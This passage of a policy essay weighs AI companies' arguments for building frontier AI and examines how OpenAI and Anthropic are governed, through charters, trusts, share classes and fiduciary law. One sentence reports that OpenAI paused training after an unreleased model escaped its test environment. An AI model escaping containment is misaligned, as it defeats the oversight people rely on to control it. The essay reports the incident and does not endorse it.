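OpenAI now puts more weight on the benefits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI and argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Google DeepMind has also relied mainly on the benefits. Its old slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. DeepMind was founded in 2010, before the other two, so it could hardly claim to be saving the field from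 a less careful leader.

All three versions depend, to different degrees, on the premises that powerful AI is inevitable, that the company's presence lowers the risk, and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

### Is it coming anyway?

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started".

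It is plausible that no single company can prevent advanced AI, since OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers would carry on if Anthropic closed. But all of them together, with their governments, might still be able to slow it down or stop it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, so they presumably don't think the pace is beyond anyone's control.

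Amodei doesn't treat inevitability as decisive either. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. If its rivals would carry on, and a careful developer always lowers the risk, stopping would make things worse even in that case. The promise makes sense only if a company can have a reason not to build AI that doesn't depend on its rivals, or if its stopping might change what they do.

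Expecting a race also helps to cause one. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had in effect affirmed his commitment to racing by saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless.

Governments have given up dangerous technology without waiting for their rivals. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. The American decision didn't stop the Soviet programme, but it is hard to believe that the world would have been safer if both countries had kept theirs.

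### Replacing a rival or joining it

Suppose the company in the release example has a careless rival whose similar model has a 3-in-1,000 chance of causing the accident, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the company's own model.

| Who releases | Chance of an accident | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rival | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Only the careful company | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | about 4 in 1,000 | about 4,000 |

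The careful company lowers the danger if its release replaces the rival's and raises it if both models come out. So if the rival would release its model anyway, that is a reason not to go ahead on these numbers, even though it sounds like the best reason to do so.

The company may not know whether its own release would keep the rival's model off the market. If the probability of that is *p*, the total risk, in thousandths, is 1 + 3(1 − *p*), which is below 3 only if *p* is more than a third. That seems optimistic, since business customers often buy from several developers and a slightly worse model can still sell at a lower price.

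The dangers might overlap, though. If the likely harm is a crime committed with whichever model is available, a second model adds little danger, and the total stays near 3. The release then does little harm, but it doesn't protect anyone.

A better defence is that the careful company makes its rivals safer. With one rival, it would have to cut that rival's risk from 3 in 1,000 to below 2 to make up for the 1 in 1,000 it adds. With five such rivals, whose risks total about 15 in 1,000, it would only have to cut each one's risk from 3 to below 2.8. Amodei's Race to the Top is a claim of this kind, and it is more plausible in a crowded field. But the company's presence can also make its rivals hurry. If each of the five rivals' risk rises from 3 to 3.2, the total goes from 15 to 17, including the company's own 1.

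Each company is also inclined to think that it is the careful one. Suppose three companies each pose a true risk of 2 in 1,000, but each believes that its own risk is 1 in 1,000 and that each of the others' is 3 in 1,000. All three could then join the race in good faith, each hoping to displace a more dangerous company, and the total risk would be about 6 in 1,000. Something like this may already have happened. OpenAI's founders wanted to get ahead of Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to start their own company.

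### What has happened to the race so far

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the following March. Holding Claude back may have delayed the commercial race by some months but didn't prevent it.

OpenAI has also held back. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it paused its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. By early September, however, it was rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its research staff were by then getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human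 work. OpenAI admitted that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs the next generation of AI with little human help. On the same day, its chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down.

Amodei's evidence that rivals copy good behaviour comes from hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is believable, but he names no companies and has an interest in the conclusion. A public example is Anthropic's commitment in September 2026 to embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee. The White House has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

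Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to safer practices and one to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That is a bad trade-off if the safer practices are still inadequate, and it may be unnecessary, since Amodei says the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind. Anthropic's prospectus is also hard to reconcile with slowing AI development. Mowshowitz reads it as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan and warning investors that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

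Anthropic has probably made its competitors somewhat more careful and the AI race somewhat faster. Nobody has shown which effect is bigger, and there is no way to observe how the past five years would have gone without the company.

### The cures and who waits for them

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows that people die because of delay too. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 20 million deaths, far more than the 1,000 expected deaths in the release example.

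But if AI is coming anyway, so are the cures. A company that thinks its rivals would otherwise build the same thing can take credit only for the difference it makes, which might be bringing the cures a few weeks sooner. It can't take full credit for the cures while arguing that the danger would exist without it.

The calculation also changes if the danger is extinction. Twenty million people are 0.25% of the world's eight billion. Even if only people now alive count, a year's delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. In a 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. That includes catastrophes short of extinction, but if extinction made up only a tenth of that chance, its probability would be at least 1%, and cutting it by more than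 a quarter would be enough to justify a year's delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could "greatly reduce the risk" that something goes seriously wrong. So someone can expect vast benefits from AI and still want to slow down, as Amodei now does.

Totals like these also leave out who gains, who loses, and the fact that nobody asked them. A 70-year-old cancer patient in Boston might reasonably want AI developers to hurry, while a healthy six-year-old in a village without a clinic would wait much longer for the cures and has more years to lose in an accident.

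The people who made the estimates stand to make a great deal of money if the answer is to build. Even an honest, hopeful engineer could easily make an error big enough to reverse the government analyst's answer in the release example. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training. He sees many huge problems with this, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities.

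### George the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a young chemist who can't find work and has a family to support. Someone offers him a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, another chemist will take the job and pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility people have for their own actions, as opposed to those of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work is about how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values.

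Critics replied that George puts his own moral purity ahead of the people the weapons will kill. Williams answered in 1976 that someone who refuses to do a terrible thing is usually thinking about the thing, not admiring his own virtue. Marshall's *The Meaning of Integrity* (2025) instead takes the case to be about whether a decent person can rationally feel torn when a moral theory gives an easy answer. On that reading, George might take the job, but he shouldn't find the decision easy.

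The AI companies' case is weaker than the one for George taking the job. George would take a post that another chemist would otherwise fill, and he would do less harm by working slowly. An AI company works alongside its rivals instead of replacing one, is paid for results, and stands to get rich if it finishes first.

"Someone else would do it" is a poor excuse for a wrong. A hired killer can't defend himself by proving that another killer would have taken the contract. If he could, the other killer could say the same, and nobody would be guilty. But taking someone's place can be justified when it makes the people at risk safer. Suppose a drunk man is about to drive a minibus home, and a woman who has had one glass of wine takes his keys and drives instead. She puts people along the road at some risk, but each of them is safer than if he had driven. She would have no such defence if she followed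 him in a second minibus. An AI company can use her defence only if it can show that it is replacing a more dangerous developer rather than adding to the risk.

### Should such a company exist?

Some people in the AI safety movement conclude that Anthropic should never have existed. One of their arguments is that dozens of its researchers work on making its models more capable, although they would have refused the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If so, trust in the company's mission has drawn talent into the AI race that would otherwise have stayed out of it.

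Anthropic's defenders have good replies. One is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying that era's models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, whereas researchers can learn from current models how AI goes wrong. He also expects good AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

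The company's size also makes other AI leaders more likely to listen to it. Within hours of the publication of Amodei's September call to slow down, Musk and Altman had backed it, and by evening Hassabis had written that it "points towards the right path forward" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Outside critics had asked for a slowdown for years without getting such a response. This is probably the best evidence that a careful company at the front of AI development can do good, but its value depends on whether anyone slows down.

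### Slowing down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would do better if none raced. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). But a company that truly fears a catastrophe may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because it should prefer slowing down to winning as long as its rivals slow down too. It mainly lacks a way to check on them, which embedded evaluators could help provide.

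The companies now agree on the general idea of pacing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the employees' letter in July, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Google DeepMind's strategy chief and its head of AI safety signed the letter, and that the signatories disagree with one another. Amodei wants democratic countries to agree on limits first and then seek a deal with China. He thinks that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

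The companies have done much less on their own. Anthropic has delayed a major training run by six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same estimates would gain about two months.

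Others doubt the companies' motives for seeking a slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks slowing frontier development would protect the companies already at the frontier. They might gain from a slowdown and still be right about the danger, so a better test of their motives is which binding commitments they would accept.

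Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that they would give up on superintelligence if building it meant people lost control of their own future. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI could promise to stop at a stated level as soon as named rivals signed the same terms, and it would lose nothing if they refused.

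## How mission-locked companies are built

A company's promise to slow down lasts only as long as its leaders want to keep it, and in an ordinary company the investors can replace those leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to address this with a mission-locked structure, a legal arrangement meant to stop investors or managers from abandoning a company's stated purpose. Most of these arrangements give someone else a power that shareholders normally have, such as electing the directors. How well they protect the public depends on what the new holder of that power can forbid and who can take the power back.

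### The capped profit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners to pay. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it set up a "capped-profit" company that could take investment but stayed under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

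OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the company. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. No investor could remove a director. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive, as they did in November 2023 when they briefly removed Sam Altman.

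The cap was also supposed to change what investors wanted. Suppose investors have put in $10 billion and can get back at most ten times that. The company can either settle for a certain value of $100 billion or take a reckless gamble with an even chance of making it worth $1 trillion or nothing. Ordinary investors would prefer the gamble, which is worth $500 billion on average. Capped investors would prefer the safe choice, because it would give them $100 billion and the gamble would give them only $50 billion on average.

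The nonprofit, however, collects all profits above the cap. It gets nothing from the safe choice and an average of $450 billion from the gamble, so the cap shifts the temptation to gamble from the investors to the directors in charge of the mission. To resist it, they would need to care about something besides money, even money for a good cause. The cap also has no effect until profits are enormous. If the investors in the release example were well below their caps, they could receive the whole $10 billion from releasing early.

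Altman told employees in May 2025 that the caps on investors' profits had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate advanced AI, but not when there were several. That October, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares.

### The public benefit corporation

Like Anthropic, OpenAI's new company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form Delaware introduced in 2013. The statute requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects and a stated public benefit, without ranking the three.

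The duty also forbids very little. A director satisfies it by making an informed decision in which he has no personal interest, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a personal interest.

Directors would be quite safe under this standard if they studied the test results, put the added chance of the accident at 1 in 2,000 and released the model. The expected harm would be smaller than the profit, and many sensible people would approve. Directors who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and kept testing would be safe too. If they put it at 1 in 1,000 and released the model anyway, their lawyers could still point to the benefit to customers of getting it early. The form therefore protects careful directors from investors who wanted the $10 billion, but it gives careless directors much the same protection.

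Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, plaintiffs there would need $20 billion of stock. At Anthropic, about 24,100 shares at the offer price would be enough. Going public has therefore let far more investors sue Anthropic, although those who want faster releases can qualify as easily as those who want slower ones.

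Shareholders who won such a suit would not gain much, because Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for many mistakes. Since 2020, that exemption has by default covered a failure to balance competing interests. A court could still order a company to change course.

The farmer in Peru is one of the people whose interests the directors must weigh, but he can't make them do it. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. His family could sue the company for negligence after an accident, as they could sue any company. The company must give its shareholders a statement about the public benefit at least every two years, but by default he isn't entitled to read it.

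The form is also fairly easy to abandon. Since 2020, a board has by default needed only a simple majority of the shareholders' votes to turn a public benefit corporation into an ordinary company, though a charter can set a stricter requirement.

Anthropic said in 2023 that its status as a public benefit corporation gave its directors "legal latitude" to weigh the public's interests, but "we didn't feel it was enough". Shareholders alone would still have been able to elect, remove or sue the directors, so the directors would have had permission to protect the public but little reason to do so.

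### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control. It announced the plan in December 2024 and dropped it in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is registered. Attorneys general enforce charity law on the public's behalf, so they could have sued to block the change.

In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, plus special shares, called Class N stock, that control who sits on the company's board. Because the Class N stock is separate from the 26% stake, the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), by Catherine Bracy and a co-author. Bracy is a campaigner in EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition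 of more than 50 groups.

In return, the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. If the caps had totaled $1 trillion (an invented figure) and the company eventually paid out $10 trillion, the old nonprofit would have received $9 trillion, while the Foundation's 26% would bring in $2.6 trillion. If the company paid out only $1 trillion, the old nonprofit would have received nothing and the Foundation would get $260 billion. On these numbers, the Foundation gains from the exchange if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion, but loses if AI is as lucrative as the company's early investors hoped. The Foundation can also receive more shares if the price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, but any new shares the company issues will shrink its percentage.

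The attorneys general attached conditions. The main ones that concern safety are:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
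- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before making significant changes to how it is governed.

The first condition exempts safety decisions from the three-way balance. In the release example, the directors couldn't weigh $10 billion of profit against the risk, and if they tried, the committee could impose the six months of testing itself. But Bracy points out that the company's charter doesn't define "safety and security decisions". A chief executive could call the release date a commercial matter, and the stricter rule would apply only if someone disputed that label.

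The condition may not remove money from the decision completely either. The Foundation's share of the early profit is $2.6 billion, which would save 26,000 people at the $100,000 a life used earlier, against 1,000 expected deaths. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. A director could argue in good faith that saving 26,000 people serves that mission, even though the money comes from a shareholder's returns. Rejecting that argument would require a rule that a charity may not endanger strangers to pay for its good works, and the conditions don't include one.

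The arrangement also relies on the Foundation's board supervising the company's, and nearly the same people sat on both when it began. Only Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chaired the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board alone. Delaware's attorney general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who don't serve on the company's board. Two such directors can question the others but can't outvote them, and the others are unlikely to condemn a release they approved as company directors.

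Bracy's coalition has asked the SEC to delay or put conditions on OpenAI's postponed share sale until the company discloses what its governance could cost investors. She adds that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has confirmed an ongoing investigation into the company. Fortune (2026) quoted one expert who said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, they wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms. Because the mission lock depends on two elected officials, its strength will depend on whether their successors are willing to refuse such requests.

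### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had to approve its structure. Its founders designed the body that oversees them, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the directors and has no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic's reasoning is close to Heath's. It argued in 2023 that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its decisions affect them, but the general public can't. The larger the externalities, the less the usual rules of corporate control will serve the public, and Anthropic expected those of AI to be "unprecedentedly large". It intended the trust to deal with "extreme events", not to interfere in ordinary business. In such events, the trust could ensure that the company's leaders had reasons to check a new model for catastrophic risks and not simply try to be first to market.

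*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the legal structure they helped to draft. Most trusts exist for named beneficiaries, such as someone's grandchildren, but Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim. This trust is of that kind, and its aim is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of those it affects. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors.

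Purpose trusts are hard to enforce because they serve an aim and have no beneficiaries who can sue. The 2023 agreement let the company enforce the trust, along with groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. If the trustees stopped caring about the public, it would be up to the company they were supposed to supervise, or its investors, to hold them to the trust's purpose.

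Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they appoint one another by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to consist of independent directors, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

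The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant at the time of the share sale. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

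The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the trustees learned that the company was about to release the model in the release example, they couldn't forbid it, but they could object and replace their directors with people who would vote to wait. That takes time and, above all, information. The 2023 agreement let the trustees ask for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but it also let the company refuse for certain reasons, including to protect customers' secrets.

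Their majority is also thin. Zinner explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors and that one of those seats needs an additional approval. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in early October that one of the four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left the trust and the other shareholders with three directors each, and the chief executive could break a tie.

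### Five kinds of share

In November 2026 Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, including extra shares for the banks that ran the sale (Anthropic, 2026). It estimated that this and a private sale to seven technology companies left it with about $117 billion. Hardly any of the buyers got a say in running the company, because Anthropic has five classes of share and sold the public only one.

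**Class A** shares are the ordinary shares. Each carries a claim on profits and one vote, but together they hold only 49.9% of the general vote.

**Class F** is a single share with the other 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it, and so decides most shareholder questions and elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute the share's voting power.

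**Class T** is the trust's single share, which elects the other four directors and has no vote on general matters.

**Class E** goes to employees other than the co-founders. It carries votes on a few specified matters and no money.

**Class N** carries the same claim on profits as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one. It mostly belongs to business partners. (The name is confusing, since OpenAI's Class N shares are the ones that control the board.)

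By Zinner's figures, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Their holdings were worth about $420 billion together at the offer price, but the shares carry no general votes, so neither company can use them to elect a director who wants faster releases. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares become Class A and regain their votes, but the buyer shares the 49.9% of the vote with everyone else.

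The filing justifies founder control by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Lichtenberg explains that if most of them can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. After that, KSL reports, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers because a raider can't replace everyone at once. Even if someone not bound by the mission gained control of Class T, the directors would have to respect the company's public benefit provisions.

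The founders have a financial stake in the company's decisions, unlike the trustees, who are supposed to be neutral. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. In the release example, that is a little over 1% of the company, so early release would make each of them about $130 million. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the financial motive a good deal. Each can keep a say over the controlling share even after giving away 98% of their stock. This arrangement limits the influence of greed on their decisions fairly well, but it also keeps outsiders from imposing consequences on them for how they use their power.

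The founders also made commitments in a letter to investors. One, paraphrased in *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), is that Anthropic may move more slowly than it could in order to make its systems safer, even if rivals gain. The letter doesn't oblige the company to slow down, but it makes it harder for shareholders to complain if the company does, since they bought their shares after reading it.

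Suppliers and spending commitments can put pressure on a company, as shareholder votes can. Five of the seven private buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Some suppliers also have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, though Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to press the company. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year of September 2026, and no share class changes what it owes. With $117 billion of new money, it could afford to lose $10 billion by delaying one model, but it couldn't do that often.

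### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 the trust's design allowed its powers to be changed in three ways. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change, or the trustees and the directors could do so until the trust gained its majority on the board. The third way was a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders act without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow along with the trust's power. Anthropic explained that people rarely get something like this right at the first attempt. Morley and colleagues acknowledged that the failsafe also "safeguards the interests of stockholders".

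For years outsiders couldn't tell how large the supermajority was. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by a critic who obtained the charter from the State of Delaware, found that the charter set a voting threshold for changing the trust's powers. This settled few of the critic's worries. By October 2026, the writer loops had found no clause in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. loops presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

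The share sale greatly strengthened the founders' position. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees special shares that would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. His summary omits the percentage of employees' votes this takes and the decisions it covers. Those details matter because a bare majority of the staff is much easier to win than three-quarters.

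An override that needs employees' support is better for the public than one that investors could use alone. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of the danger from AI, and in July some of them signed the call for a way to slow its development. But most employees also own shares, and the chief executive decides who is hired and fired. If the trust tried to stop a release that the founders wanted, the founders would be asking their own staff to settle the dispute.

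The two companies' structures, as they stood in early December 2026, compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Public benefit corporation with a trust and a founders' share |
| Who chooses the board | The Foundation, almost entirely | The trust chooses four of seven directors, and the founders' share in effect chooses three |
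| Controlling body's financial stake | 26% when the structure began | None for the trust, about $20 billion of stock for each founder |
| Who outside management can halt a release | The Foundation's safety committee, directly | The trust, only by changing its directors |
| Investors' say over the board | Very little | A vote that can't change the outcome while the founders vote together |
| Who can loosen the lock | The Foundation and the company, after notice to the attorneys general | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
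| Who can go to court for the mission | The two attorneys general, and shareholders with 2% | Shareholders with $2 million of stock, and under the trust's 2023 terms the company and long-standing large shareholders |

On paper, OpenAI has the stronger check, because a committee can stop a model's release without replacing anyone, and two public officials can go to court if the company breaks its terms. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, Anthropic's trustees have no share in the profits from a release, and none of them sits on the board they judge. Anthropic's model came out better in the paper that Fortune described, although the paper was written before the share sale gave the founders their majority. Neither company gives the people at risk a vote, and only OpenAI's structure lets an official go to court on their behalf.

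## Whether a duty to investors can license harm to outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual structures partly because their founders feared what investors might demand. Most companies have no such protection, and executives who released a dangerous product could say they owed it to their shareholders. They might mean that the law left them no choice, or that loyalty to investors made the release right. Both claims go further than shareholder theory does. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate* says people wrongly describe the theory as requiring managers to do anything for profit.

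### What an ordinary board may choose

Fiduciary law is very strict about some things, such as secretly taking a business opportunity. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) describes a New York case in which two men leased and developed an old property together. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered one of them, Salmon, a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling his partner, Meinhard. The court held that Salmon should have disclosed the offer and let Meinhard share in it. A director who secretly took a deal that belonged to the company would also breach a fiduciary duty.

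Courts are far more relaxed about how hard directors pursue profit. Latsonas describes maximising shareholders' profits as the single aim of a traditional company, and many executives would agree. But judges rarely enforce that aim, because under the business judgment rule they presume that a board's decision was honest and informed. Before a judge will examine the decision itself, a shareholder has to overcome that presumption, usually by showing a conflict of interest, gross carelessness or bad faith.

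In 1968 an Illinois court applied the rule to the Chicago Cubs baseball team, whose president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. A shareholder complained that the team was losing money and that Wrigley cared more about the neighbourhood around the stadium. The judges dismissed the case. They suggested that a declining neighbourhood might hurt the company in the long run, and they didn't ask Wrigley to prove it.

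People who think the law demands maximum profit usually cite Dodge v. Ford. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends, although his company had a surplus of about $112 million. He wanted to build a new plant and cut car prices, and spoke of spreading the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares and had started making cars themselves, sued. In 1919 Michigan's Supreme Court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million, writing that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". But it let Ford build the plant and left his prices alone, remarking that judges are not business experts.

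eBay v. Newmark is a more recent case, from Delaware. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that publishes most of its classified advertisements free, and eBay owned 28% of it. The two men adopted a "poison pill" that would have made it ruinously expensive for eBay to buy more shares or sell its stake to a single large buyer. They said they were protecting the site's community-minded culture. In 2010 the judge struck the measure down, holding that directors of a for-profit company can't defend such a device by openly aiming not to maximise the company's value for its shareholders. He didn't order them to charge for more advertisements.

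In 2014 the US Supreme Court decided a case about Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops whose owners objected on religious grounds to covering certain contraceptives for employees. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that modern corporate law does not require companies "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else". He gave the example of a company that, with its owners' agreement, spends more on pollution control than the law demands. The remark has limited force because the case wasn't about directors' duties, which are mostly set by state law. Owners' agreement is also easier to get in a family firm than in a company with millions of shareholders.

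The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes influential summaries of the law, held that a company may take account of "ethical considerations that are reasonably regarded as appropriate to the responsible conduct of business" without requiring its owners to agree (quoted in Boatright, 1994, *Fiduciary Duties and the Shareholder-Management Relation*). Judges often consult the Institute's work but don't have to follow it.

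The board in the release example would therefore be quite safe if it kept testing. It could say that it doubted its own estimate of the risk, that customers would trust a careful company more, or that an accident might destroy the business. A judge would be unlikely to check the earlier calculation that early release is worth $8.5 billion to shareholders on average. But if the directors recorded that waiting would cost shareholders $8.5 billion, would never benefit them, and was purely for the sake of strangers, they would give a plaintiff the kind of admission that hurt craigslist's directors. They would probably still win, but their lawyers would urge them to record a different reason, because stating the best reason for waiting is legally riskier than waiting.

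### Where the choice narrows

Directors have much less freedom when they are selling the company. Under a 1986 Delaware decision about the cosmetics company Revlon, a board that has decided to sell control for cash must seek the best price reasonably available. In *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, explains that courts have to be stricter at such moments because the market forces that normally stop managers from being too generous with shareholders' money work poorly on managers in their last period in charge.

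Suppose two buyers wanted the company in the release example, and the higher bidder planned to release the model at once. The directors would find it hard to justify accepting a lower cash bid from a buyer who promised to finish the tests. They could generally decline to sell at all, so a board worried about safety should consider this constraint on choosing a buyer before it starts an auction.

Shareholders can also vote out directors who have done nothing unlawful. According to *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025), large institutional investors press managers for immediate returns and threaten to replace those who don't deliver. Such threats may explain why executives feel they have no choice, but directors have no legal duty to keep their seats.

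Leo Strine wrote that article after serving as Delaware's chief justice. In 2011, as a lower-court judge, he had heard a case that followed an explosion that killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy. Shareholders accused Massey's directors of putting coal production ahead of safety law. Strine wrote that directors can't be loyal to a company "by knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law". This principle holds even if the fines are smaller than the profit or every shareholder would have approved.

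Delaware directors must also make a good-faith effort to find out whether their company is obeying the law. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of hearing about it.

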